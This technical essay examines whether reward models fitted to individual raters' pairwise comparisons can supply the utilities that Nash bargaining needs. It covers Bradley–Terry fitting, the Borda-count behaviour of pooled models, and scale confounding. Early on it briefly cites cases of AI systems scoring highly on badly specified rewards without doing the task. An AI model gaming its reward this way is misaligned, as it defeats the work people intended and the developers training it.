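# Reward models of individual people as sources of utilities for bargaining

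## Comparisons, reward models and the utilities that bargaining needs

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives each output of an AI system a number representing how good people find it. Developers fit reward models to comparisons, in which a person (a rater) marks which of two outputs for the same prompt they prefer. They usually pool every rater's comparisons and fit one function to them. A smaller number of researchers record who made each comparison and estimate a separate function for each person or group. Because people want different things from the same system, a single function has to blend their preferences, whereas separate functions let the designer choose openly how to combine them. One way to combine them is the bargaining solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, which picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains.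 It requires a utility for each party, meaning each person or group whose interests count in the bargain, and not every number that tracks what people like can serve as one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error against a numerical reward. Designers can often write down the reward for a game, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which a system scored highly on a badly specified reward without doing the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gets the reward from people instead. In the version that the survey covers, developers first learn a reward model from the feedback and then use it to train the policy, the part of the system that produces outputs. This separation lets developers test the reward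 model by itself and train the policy on outputs that no human has judged. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons of outputs, so they produce no separate reward model to use in an explicit bargain.

Why comparisons and not marks out of ten? People often find them easier to give, as Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, point out. The price is that each one carries very little: x over y, or y over x. To turn such answers into numbers, developers need an assumption about how a person's choices depend on their rewards, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 (Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s), and chess ratings use the same formula. It makes the probability of choosing output x over output y depend only on the difference between their rewards:

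P(x over y) = σ(R(x) − R(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, the rater picks x half the time. If the reward for x is higher by 1, the rater picks x 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

Fitting runs this formula backwards. Write w_i for the output that the rater chose in comparison i, and l_i for the one they rejected. Given some reward function R, the probability of all n answers is the product of the n individual probabilities, and its logarithm is

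log-likelihood(R) = Σ_i log σ(R(w_i) − R(l_i)).

The fitted reward is the function that makes this sum as large as possible. Suppose a rater sees the same two outputs ten times and picks x seven times. The best fit sets the difference in rewards to log(7/3), about 0.85, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. In practice raters hardly ever see a pair twice, so the model has to generalise across outputs. Zhong and colleagues use a pretrained model to turn each prompt and output into a list of d features, and define the reward as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. Fitting means finding the weights.

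With M parties, each party m gets its own reward function R_m. The sum then runs over all M × n comparisons, and the term for each comparison uses the reward function of the party that gave it. Fitting a single R to all the comparisons gives a pooled model.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, and an analyst cannot learn from comparisons where a person's zero lies. The shape of σ sets the unit, with one unit of reward being the difference at which a person chooses the better output 73% of the time. This unit is a convention. Chess ratings use another, in which 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten, and the same results fit equally well in either unit.

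Training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. A policy is usually random, giving each possible output some probability, and training maximises the expected reward, which is the average reward weighted by those probabilities. This assumes that rewards can be meaningfully averaged. An even chance of rewards 0 and 1 counts as exactly as good as a certain 0.5, although nobody asked the raters about chances.

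### What the numbers in a utility mean

A utility function assigns higher numbers to better options. Kinds of utility differ in what else the numbers mean, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by how the numbers can be changed without changing what they mean.

An ordinal utility records only a ranking. For three options A, B and C, the numbers 1, 0.6, 0 and the numbers 100, 7, −3 are the same ordinal utility, because any transformation that preserves the order is allowed. In a cardinal utility the differences also have meaning, and the only allowed changes are multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the first set of numbers is a cardinal utility, the person's step from C to B is one and a half times as large as their step from B to A, and that ratio stays the same under every allowed change. The Stanford Encyclopedia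 of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that if each person's zero and unit can vary separately, gains can be compared within one person but not between two people. A utility of 0.6 for party 1 then can't be compared with a utility of 0.6 for party 2.

Where might cardinal numbers come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found them in choices between lotteries. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, sums up their theory with a Mr. Smith who expects a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or the toss of a coin to decide between them. Smith must be able to rank all such prospects, mixtures included. The ranking must be transitive, and swapping one prospect for another that he finds equally good must never matter, even inside a mixture. There is also a continuity condition: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. When Smith's preferences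 meet these conditions, there is a function u that ranks all prospects correctly and has the property

u(A with probability p, otherwise C) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C).

This is Smith's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. It is cardinal, so any c·u + k with c > 0 represents his preferences equally well. It can be measured by setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 and finding the probability p at which Smith is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p. That probability is u(B).

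A Bradley–Terry reward is also cardinal in form, but its differences come from how consistently a person chooses between two outputs offered with certainty, while differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility come from the risks the person would accept. The definitions don't guarantee that these differences agree.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash considers two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. Each possible agreement gives a pair of utilities, one for each person, and these pairs form the feasible set S. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is the pair of utilities they get if they agree on nothing. Nash assumes they can also agree on a lottery between agreements, so every point on the line segment between two feasible points is feasible too. This makes S convex, which Nash's argument relies on. Convexity also depends on von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because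 the value of a lottery lies on the straight line between the values of its prizes only when utility has the averaging property above.

What would a reasonable rule choose from S? Nash laid down conditions for it, and Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states them as four axioms:

1. Invariance. If one party's utilities change zero or unit, the solution changes with them and corresponds to the same agreement as before.
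2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the solution to a large problem is still feasible in a smaller one contained in it, with the same disagreement point, it is the solution to the smaller one as well.
3. Symmetry. If the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, both get the same utility.
4. Pareto optimality. The rule never picks an outcome when some other feasible outcome is better for one party and no worse for the other.

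Exactly one rule satisfies all four. It picks the feasible point, at least as good as d for both parties, that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

The proof depends on invariance, which lets us shift the zeros so that d = (0, 0) and choose the units so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u₁ + u₂ above 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line from (1, 1) to that point feasible, and points on that line close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So S fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry and Pareto optimality would make (1, 1) the solution. Since S contains (1, 1), the independence axiom makes it the solution for S too. Undoing the change of zeros and units gives the product rule for the original utilities.

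Replacing u₁ with c·u₁ + k also shows the invariance directly. The disagreement value d₁ becomes c·d₁ + k, so the gain u₁ − d₁ is multiplied by c. The product is therefore multiplied by c for every outcome, and the same outcome still maximizes it. The constant k cancels only because it shifts the disagreement value by the same amount as the utility of every outcome.

Roth showed that the same rule follows if Pareto optimality is replaced by the weaker-looking requirement that each party gain something. His argument holds for any number of parties. The rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of their gains, log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + …, which Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023) use in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* to balance training objectives in a neural network.

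Two other rules appear alongside Nash's in most of this literature. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the parties' utilities (or, equivalently, their average), and the egalitarian rule maximises the utility of the worst-off party. Both need more than cardinal utilities. The utilitarian rule needs a common unit, since multiplying one party's utilities by ten gives that party ten times the weight. The egalitarian rule needs the parties' levels of utility to be comparable so that it can identify the worst-off party.

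Nash's rule needs no comparisons of utility between people. Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets a short list of mild conditions, and the economist Amartya Sen proved that this still holds when the rankings are replaced by cardinal utilities that can't be compared between people. One of Arrow's conditions is that the ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y. Nash's rule violates this condition because its ranking also depends on their utilities for a third outcome, the disagreement point d. (The condition is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from Nash's axiom of that name.) The rule therefore needs a disagreement point instead of comparisons between people, and choosing that point is a practical problem when the only data are people's comparisons between options.

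### Two parties, three options

An example adapted from Zhong and colleagues shows how much the cardinal part of the utilities matters. Party 1 ranks three outputs A over B over C, with utilities 1, b and 0, where b lies between 0 and 1. Party 2 has the reverse ranking, with the same utilities from best to worst. Both parties get 0 if they disagree, so each regards its least favourite output as no better than no deal.

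Choosing A gives the utilities (1, 0), whose product is 0, and the product for C is also 0. That leaves B, which gives (b, b) and a product of b², and a fair coin flip between A and C, which gives each party an expected utility of 0.5 and a product of 0.25.

If b = 0.6, B's product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which beats the coin flip's 0.25. Mixing B with some chance of A or C only lowers the product, so B is the Nash solution. If b = 0.4, B's product is 0.16 and the coin flip wins. At b = 0.5 the two tie. Zhong and colleagues use b = 0.5 in the original example and have the Nash rule select B. They don't mention the lottery there, and their analysis of Nash welfare considers only policies that give one definite output per prompt.

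Both parties' rankings are the same in the two cases, so an analyst who knew only the rankings, even perfectly, could not tell which agreement to recommend. When b is 0.6, party 1 finds B as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, and so prefers B to an even chance of A or C. Party 2 also prefers B to the even chance. When b is 0.4, both prefer the even chance. de Clippel (2009) describes the Nash solution as "ordinally invariant" over von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences, meaning that it depends only on how each party ranks lotteries. Rankings of the certain outputs alone are not enough to apply it.

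The other two rules give the same result as Nash's here as long as both parties' utilities are on the same scale. The last column below shows the results after doubling party 2's utilities, which doesn't change party 2's preferences.

| Rule | b = 0.6 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6, party 2's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | B | Coin flip between A and C | B |
| Utilitarian | B | A, C or any lottery between them | C |
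| Egalitarian | B | Coin flip between A and C | A with probability 0.375, otherwise B |

Doubling party 2's utilities makes the utilitarian rule choose party 2's favourite outcome, because 0 + 2 is more than 0.6 + 1.2. It shifts the egalitarian rule's choice towards party 1, whose 0.6 now looks like the smaller share. The Nash solution is the only one of the three that doesn't change.

Its protection against shifts of the zero is less reliable in practice. Zhong and colleagues multiply the parties' expected rewards without subtracting a disagreement value, and add a fixed constant to every reward to make all the factors positive. The constant cancels from every comparison, but they note that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. This happens in the example when b = 0.4 and only a definite choice of A, B or C is allowed. With a constant of 0.5, B scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81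 and A and C each score 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With a constant of 1, B scores 1.96 and A and C each score 2. The comparisons are the same in both cases, but the winner changes because the constant raises the value of every option without raising the zero from which the product measures gains.

Suppose party 1's Bradley–Terry rewards for A, B and C are exactly 1, b and 0. With b = 0.6, party 1 would choose A over B about 60% of the time and B over C about 65% of the time. With b = 0.4, the two figures are reversed. The choice between B and a coin flip between A and C therefore depends on a difference of about five percentage points in party 1's answers. Now suppose party 2's rewards are the same numbers in reverse, and both parties give equally many answers to each pair. In the pooled dataset, B wins about 52% of its comparisons at b = 0.6 and about 48% at b = 0.4, while A and C each win half of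 their comparisons with each other at any b. At b = 0.5, as in the original example, each output beats each other output exactly half the time, so a single reward model fitted to everybody gives A, B and C the same score, as it would if nobody cared which output they got.

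## What one model fitted to everybody's comparisons measures

In the example with A, B and C, the pooled model gave all three outputs the same score because each won half of its comparisons. Win rates also decide the pooled ranking in less symmetrical cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to everybody's comparisons ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an output to the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2014) had reached similar results, but without considering hidden context, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects the answers but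 isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the hidden context that matters most for bargaining. Other examples are a rater's passing mood and an instruction to judge one batch of outputs for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

### From the fit to the Borda count

Take a finite set of outputs and suppose that randomly drawn raters compare every pair equally often, and so many times that chance no longer affects the results. Write p(x, y) for the share of comparisons in which x beats y, and let the fit choose any number at all as the reward R(x) of each output. Each pair then contributes

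p(x, y) · log σ(R(x) − R(y)) + p(y, x) · log σ(R(y) − R(x))

to the log-likelihood. A small increase in R(x) changes this contribution at the rate p(x, y) − σ(R(x) − R(y)), which is the actual share of wins minus the predicted share. At the best fit, no small change to any reward helps, so for every output x these differences add up to zero:

Σ_{y≠x} σ(R(x) − R(y)) = Σ_{y≠x} p(x, y).

The fit therefore predicts the correct total of wins for each output. The right-hand side is the output's Borda total, which is its Borda count multiplied by the number of rivals. The rewards follow the same order as these totals. If we add ½ to both sides, as if x had also been compared with itself, then since σ(0) = ½ the left-hand side becomes H(R(x)), where H(t) = Σ_y σ(t − R(y)) and the sum runs over all outputs. H is the same function for every output and always increases with t, so one output has a larger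 reward than another exactly when it has a larger Borda total.

An output that wins all its comparisons would need an infinite reward. A penalty on large rewards prevents this by adding a term λR(x), with λ > 0, to the left-hand side. This term also increases with the reward, so the order stays the same.

Now suppose that 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and that everyone answers according to their ranking. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for a total of 1.4. C's total is 0.4. The pooled model puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. Solving the equations gives rewards of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply these predictions:

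| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the errors cancel within each output's total.

If the developer drops C from the dataset, A beats B by 60 to 40 and the pooled model ranks A first, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. With C included, B ranked first because the 40% who prefer B put C between B and A, so their preference counted as two places. The 60% who prefer A put C last, so theirs counted as only one, and two places from 40% of raters outweigh one place from 60%. This violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on people's views of those two.

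### Why real reward models match it only roughly

Developers usually sample outputs from a policy rather than choosing pairs uniformly from a fixed list, and the policy produces some outputs much more often than others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) derives the fit for two outputs drawn independently from the same policy. The fitted model matches each output's win rate against that policy, so frequent outputs count for more as opponents. The argument with H still works if each term is weighted by the output's sampling probability, and the pooled ranking follows the weighted win rates. In the 60/40 example, if the policy produces A and B equally often, B ranks first when C makes up more than a fifth of the samples, and A ranks first when C makes up less.

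Munos and colleagues also proved that whenever a Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all the pairwise shares exactly, some change in the sampling probabilities changes the differences between rewards. Disagreement among raters usually makes an exact fit impossible, as the table shows. Training makes the problem worse because it changes the policy, and a reward fitted to the old policy's outputs scores a new output relative to outputs that the new policy may rarely produce. Munos and colleagues conclude that a developer who collects data in several rounds has to relearn the reward each time.

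Even the weighted version fails if some pairs come up more often for other reasons. An output compared mostly with weak ones wins often without getting a high reward, just as a chess player doesn't reach a high rating by beating beginners.

Limited data causes a different problem. When every pair gets the same number of answers, the theorem applies to the observed shares, which vary by chance. If 25 randomly drawn raters compare each pair in the 60/40 example, A gets the higher total in about one dataset in six. With 100 raters per pair, this happens about 3% of the time. Real datasets have far fewer raters per pair, so the model has to estimate most shares from answers about similar outputs.

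It can do that only if the reward function is constrained, and the theorem then fails. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of an output's features, and proves that the Bradley–Terry fit can then violate a unanimous preference. In one version of the paper's example, outputs D, E and F have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). One group of raters values the sum of the two features, so it ranks D first, then E, then F. The other group wants as little as possible of the first feature and ignores the second, so it ranks them in the opposite order. If the first group is the majority, the raters split in the same proportion on all three pairs, and the best fit makes the gap between D and E equal to the gap between E and F, which is possible only if the reward ignores the second feature.

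Now add an output F′ very close to F, say (−0.01, 0.02), which has slightly less of the first feature but more than makes up for it in the second. The first group prefers F′ to F because the sum is larger, and the second group prefers it because the first feature is smaller. The fitted reward depends only on the first feature and is lower for F′ than for F. (Ge and colleagues add near-copies of all three outputs so that the extra comparisons hardly change the weights.) This can't happen with an unrestricted reward, because if everyone prefers one output to another, the preferred one also does at least as well against every third output.

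*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a more flexible function need not solve the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, there is a dataset on which the fit goes against a unanimous preference. The same holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the size of their parameters. They explain that when raters disagree about a pair, a large reward difference in either direction lowers the likelihood, so disagreement keeps the fitted rewards small. Within that limit, the fit favours comparisons that are common or that involve very different outputs, and a pair as close as F and F′ hardly affects the likelihood. These datasets are built to make the fit fail, so they don't show how often large reward models go against unanimous raters.

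For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fitted model agrees with unanimous raters in an idealised case, where the feature differences between compared outputs all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Choosing which pairs to compare is therefore a possible remedy. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting method, and its algorithm produces fewer violations than the linear Bradley–Terry fit. Either remedy would improve the pooled ranking without recovering who preferred what.

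### What pooling does to strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful, and some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other answers. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 from the information, while the other 80% lose 1 by having to read it. Mean utility is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the information helps on average. But it wins only 20% of its comparisons, so the pooled model gives it a reward of log(0.2/0.8), about −1.39, relative to leaving it out. The reward would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000 instead of 10.

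This assumes that users always choose the answer they like better. People who care less may choose less consistently, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If that model holds for each user with these utilities, the low-income students choose the information almost every time and the others choose it 27% of the time. The information's share of the choices rises to about 42%, so it still loses. Raising the low-income students' gain beyond 10 has almost no effect, because they already choose the information almost every time.

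A Nash bargain isn't judged by mean utility, because adding gains across groups requires a common unit. If the disagreement point were a chatbot that never mentions the grant, Nash's rule would also reject the information on its own, because the majority would lose. It could accept a package that paired the information with something for the majority. Finding such a package requires knowing each group's gains and losses separately, which the pooled reward doesn't provide.

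The pooled ranking can differ from the ranking by mean utility even when a majority prefers the output with the higher mean in every pair. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, output X is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Y is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who likes X, and 1 to the others. Z is worth 2 to everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and a majority prefers X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z. The Borda totals are 1.2 for X and 1.3 for Y, so the pooled model ranks Y first. X's total depends only on its winning 60% of the time, not on how much more it is worth to the people who like it.

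Each person's utility for an output can be written as the average over people plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking agrees with the ranking by mean utility if the deviations for different outputs are independent and have the same distribution, with the mild requirement that small differences between deviations can occur. The rankings agree because an output with a higher mean then has a better chance against any third output than one with a lower mean, and wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two. The grant information doesn't meet the condition, because its deviations are +8.8 for the low-income students and −2.2 for everyone else, while an answer that everyone values at 0 has no deviations.

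Independence is a strong assumption about people. It means that someone's unusual liking for one output doesn't help predict what else they like. If that were true, a person's past comparisons would predict their preferences about new outputs no better than the population average does, and there would be little reason to fit a model to each person.

When the condition fails, better statistics may not help. Consider two populations in which everyone values output A at 0. In the first, half the people value output B at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. If people always choose the output they like better, both populations split evenly, however many comparisons the developer collects. Any method that uses only the unlabelled comparisons must therefore return the same ranking for both populations, which is wrong for at least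 one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no such method can always recover the ranking by mean utility. The proof assumes that choices reveal only which output a person prefers, not how strongly. If choices were noisy, the shares would differ, and how much could be learned from the noise would depend on what it represents.

Pooled shares can also hide which option is the compromise. In the tie from the earlier example, B was the middle option for both parties. If one party ranked the options B, A, C and the other ranked them C, A, B, every pair would still split evenly, but the middle option would be A. A developer who has discarded the names attached to the comparisons can still compute some voting rules from the shares, such as counting how many rivals each output beats by a majority. These rules give the same result in both cases because the shares are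 identical.

Another result of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the Borda count treats strength of preference in general. When people follow their utilities,

Borda count of x = average over people i of F_i(u_i(x)),

where F_i(u) is the fraction of outputs that person i values at less than u, with ties counting half. (For this formula the count includes a comparison of x with itself, which counts as half a win and doesn't affect the ranking.) F_i turns a utility into a percentile. A person's favourite output is at the top of their scale whether they like it a little or would give up a great deal for it. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, F_i is S-shaped, so it separates middling outputs well and flattens the differences at both ends. Mean utility uses the same average without F_i.

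*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* tests the theory that a reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons follows the Borda count, which is an option's average percentile in people's rankings. In its synthetic data, the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upwards, half the people value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. Mean utility therefore equals the number itself, and the best option is 1. The Borda count rises steadily to about 0.9 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8, and climbs back only to 0.55 at 1. By that measure the best option is just under 0.8, and option 1 only ties with option 0.45. The fitted reward followed the Borda count closely and departed from mean utility. To account for such hidden differences between people, the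 paper proposes distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of utilities for each output and so shows which outputs divide people.

### The case for the Borda count

Flattening strong preferences can be a good thing. Suppose that 1% of users value an abusive output at 1,000 and the other 99% value it at −5. Its mean utility is about 5, so a system that maximised the mean would choose it over a neutral output worth 0 to everyone. The pooled model ranks the abusive output lower because 99% of users prefer the neutral one. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they don't always consider underweighting strong preferences a fault.

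The percentile scale runs from 0 to 1 for everybody, so nobody gains influence by having larger utilities. It is also practical because it requires only rankings, which are much easier to infer from comparisons than strength of preference. A designer could defend using it as a way of giving people equal weight. But as Zhong and colleagues point out, a developer who pools comparisons makes such a choice without stating it. The developer also lets the sampling policy determine part of the scale, since a percentile depends on which other outputs people saw. And the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences.

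In the 60/40 example the Borda winner, B, looks like a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Whether B is also the Nash solution depends on how much the larger group values it. If each group is one party, with a utility of 1 for its favourite output and 0 for its least favourite or for no deal, then B is worth 1 to the smaller group and some value b to the larger one. If b is at least 0.5, the Nash solution is B. If b is 0.2, the solution is a lottery that gives A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, because the larger group loses a lot by settling for B. Raters who always follow their rankings give the same answers whatever b is, so the pooled model puts B first in both cases.

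## What one person's comparisons fix about their utility, and what they leave open

A developer who records which rater gave each answer can fit a separate reward to each rater, but that alone doesn't settle how much a rater values an option they rank between two others. Suppose the developer has unlimited data from one rater, Maria, who compares every pair of outputs as many times as the developer likes. She never tires, never remembers an earlier answer and never changes her preferences, but she doesn't always answer the same question the same way. The developer then knows the exact probability that she picks any given output over any other.

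### The zero and the unit

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each probability P that Maria picks x over y gives a difference in reward:

R(x) − R(y) = log(P / (1 − P)).

If a person picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, A's reward is log 4 ≈ 1.39 above B's, and B's is log 9 ≈ 2.20 above C's. Adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change any prediction, so the analyst can set C's reward to 0, which makes B's 2.20 and A's 3.58.

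Raters compare outputs for the same prompt, so the analyst can add a different constant to the reward for each prompt without contradicting their answers. These constants add the same amount to every policy's expected reward, so the analyst can still work out how much better one policy is for Maria than another. But the analyst can't tell from her answers how either policy compares with something she never saw as an option, such as having no chatbot.

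The unit depends on why Maria picks A over B only 80% of the time. In the usual account, she has a stable utility u for each output, a random disturbance is added to each utility whenever she chooses, and she picks the output with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow what statisticians call an extreme value distribution, then

P(x over y) = σ((u(x) − u(y)) / s),

where s is her noise scale, which is proportional to the standard deviation of the disturbances. The fitted difference in reward is therefore (u(x) − u(y)) / s. In the table, Tom has the same utilities as Maria and twice her noise scale.

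| | Maria, s = 1 | Tom, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A over B | 80% | 67% |
| Picks B over C | 90% | 75% |
| Picks A over C | 97% | 86% |
| Fitted rewards for A, B, C | 3.58, 2.20, 0 | 1.79, 1.10, 0 |
| B's place between C (0) and A (1) | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Tom's rewards are half as large as Maria's. Suppose Lena is as consistent as Maria but has utilities of 1.79, 1.10 and 0. She then answers every question with the same probabilities as Tom. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether a rater has strong preferences and unsteady judgement, like Tom, or mild preferences and steady judgement, like Lena. Even saying that Lena cares half as much as Tom requires a unit from outside the comparisons, such as what each of them would pay for a better output.

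B has the same position between C and A for both Maria and Tom because the noise scale cancels when one difference in reward is divided by another. This position is the number b from the earlier two-party example. Nash's rule needs only such ratios and a disagreement point. A rule that adds up fitted rewards would give Maria twice Tom's influence because she is more consistent.

The unit also affects training for one person. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from the starting model. Under the standard penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(R/β), where R is the output's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a policy trained for Tom stays closer to the original than one trained for Maria, although they have the same utilities.

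All the cardinal information in a Bradley–Terry reward comes from inconsistency in the rater's choices. If a rater always ranks A over B over C, only a penalty on large rewards keeps the fit finite, as with an output that wins all its comparisons. Suppose the developer penalises the sum of the squared rewards. Reversing the ranking and changing the sign of every reward gives the same fitting problem, so B's reward must equal its own negative, which makes it 0, and A and C must be equally far from it on either side. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is therefore at 0.5 for every perfectly consistent rater, whatever they would give up to get A instead of B.

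### When preferences look like noise

Researchers who model choices of appliances, travel routes or fishing sites have argued for years about whether they can separate a person's tastes from the scale of the noise in their choices. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) describes the noise as the effect of everything that influences a person's choices but isn't in the model. Because utility has no unit, each estimated coefficient is a taste multiplied by a scale.

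On this account, a rater's noise scale depends partly on the reward model. Suppose Maria cares about accuracy and humour, but the model's features capture only accuracy. Her liking for jokes then looks like noise. If the noise is normally distributed, and differences in humour contribute three times as much variance as the rest of it, adding a humour feature would double the estimated weight on accuracy and make Maria look twice as consistent, even though her preferences are the same.

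Some researchers had argued that much of the apparent variation in people's tastes is a pure scale effect, in which all of a person's coefficients are larger or smaller together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) proposed a model that gives each person their own tastes and their own scale, and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets. Many later papers used the model to claim that they had separated taste from scale.

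Hess and Train argue that these claims are wrong, extending an argument that Hess and Rose made in 2012. With ten coefficients, a model that lets every pair vary together freely needs 45 correlation parameters, while the generalised model in its usual form has one. Anything that makes the coefficients rise and fall together affects this one parameter. In Hess and Train's example of people choosing appliances, those who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which raises the correlation between the two coefficients. Other people dislike borrowing and want rebates instead, which lowers the correlation, and differences in scale raise it again. An estimated correlation of 0.3 is the net result of all three, and the researcher can't tell how much each contributes. A model can separate taste from scale by assuming, for example, that tastes follow a normal distribution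 and scales a log-normal one, but the separation then comes from the assumption.

More answers from each person don't help, because they only make the estimate of taste multiplied by scale more precise.

The same problem affects reward models. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) fitted rewards that vary from user to user, and the scales came out vastly different. This makes it harder to train one policy to serve all the users, so they replace each reward with the user's average probability of preferring that output, which can't go above 1. They say that comparisons contain no information about scale, but under the Bradley–Terry model comparisons do determine a scale, though it combines strength of preference with consistency. Their example is that rewards of 100 and 50 fit an answer exactly as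 well as 50 and 0, which moves the zero and leaves the difference at 50. Doubling the rewards from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 would raise the predicted probability of choosing the first output from 73% to 88%, which could be checked against the data.

### Four premises

The case for putting Maria's fitted reward into a Nash bargain rests on four premises:

1. The probability that she picks x over y depends only on the difference between her utilities for x and y, and rises with it.
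2. The logistic curve correctly describes how it rises.
3. Her noise scale is the same for every pair.
4. The utility that explains her choices between outputs also explains her choices between lotteries.

If all four hold, the fitted reward is her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility divided by s, plus a constant. The zero and unit stay unknown, but a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no fixed zero or unit anyway.

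In a letter to the psychologist Duncan Luce, the statistician Leonard Savage challenged the idea that only differences in utility matter. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) retells his example. A boy leans slightly towards a pony over an ordinary bicycle, and slightly towards a better bicycle over the pony, but he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If he follows each slight leaning 52% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that he picks the better bicycle over the ordinary one 54% of the time, though he actually picks it nearly every time. Luce and the philosopher Patrick Suppes discussed the example in 1965 and conceded that they couldn't fully answer it.

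A much steeper curve than the logistic could fit those three probabilities. Adding a pony with a saddle, which the boy always prefers to the pony without one, can rule out every rising curve. Since he slightly prefers the plain pony to the ordinary bicycle, the saddled pony's utility must exceed the bicycle's by more than it exceeds the plain pony's, so he should always choose the saddled pony over the bicycle too. But a saddle is unlikely to make him that certain. The same can happen with a chatbot's outputs. A rater may always choose a letter over the same letter with a spelling mistake, yet waver between either version and a letter in a very different style.

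Some preferences fit no reward. If Maria usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, any numbers assigned to the three get at least one pair wrong. For such cycles, Zhong and colleagues work directly with the preference probabilities and look for a policy that does at least as well as any other in a direct comparison, so their method produces no utilities to bargain with.

Wavering can also come from changes in what a person wants. Baccelli and Mongin distinguish theories that place the randomness in the choice from those that place it in the preferences behind the choice. Suppose Maria wants short answers on workdays and long ones at weekends, and always knows which she wants. If she makes the same number of comparisons each day, she picks the short output five times out of seven, and the fitted difference in utility is log(5/2) ≈ 0.92. That difference would be the same if she found long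 answers unbearable on workdays. The Pell Grant example works the same way, but with groups of people instead of days of the week.

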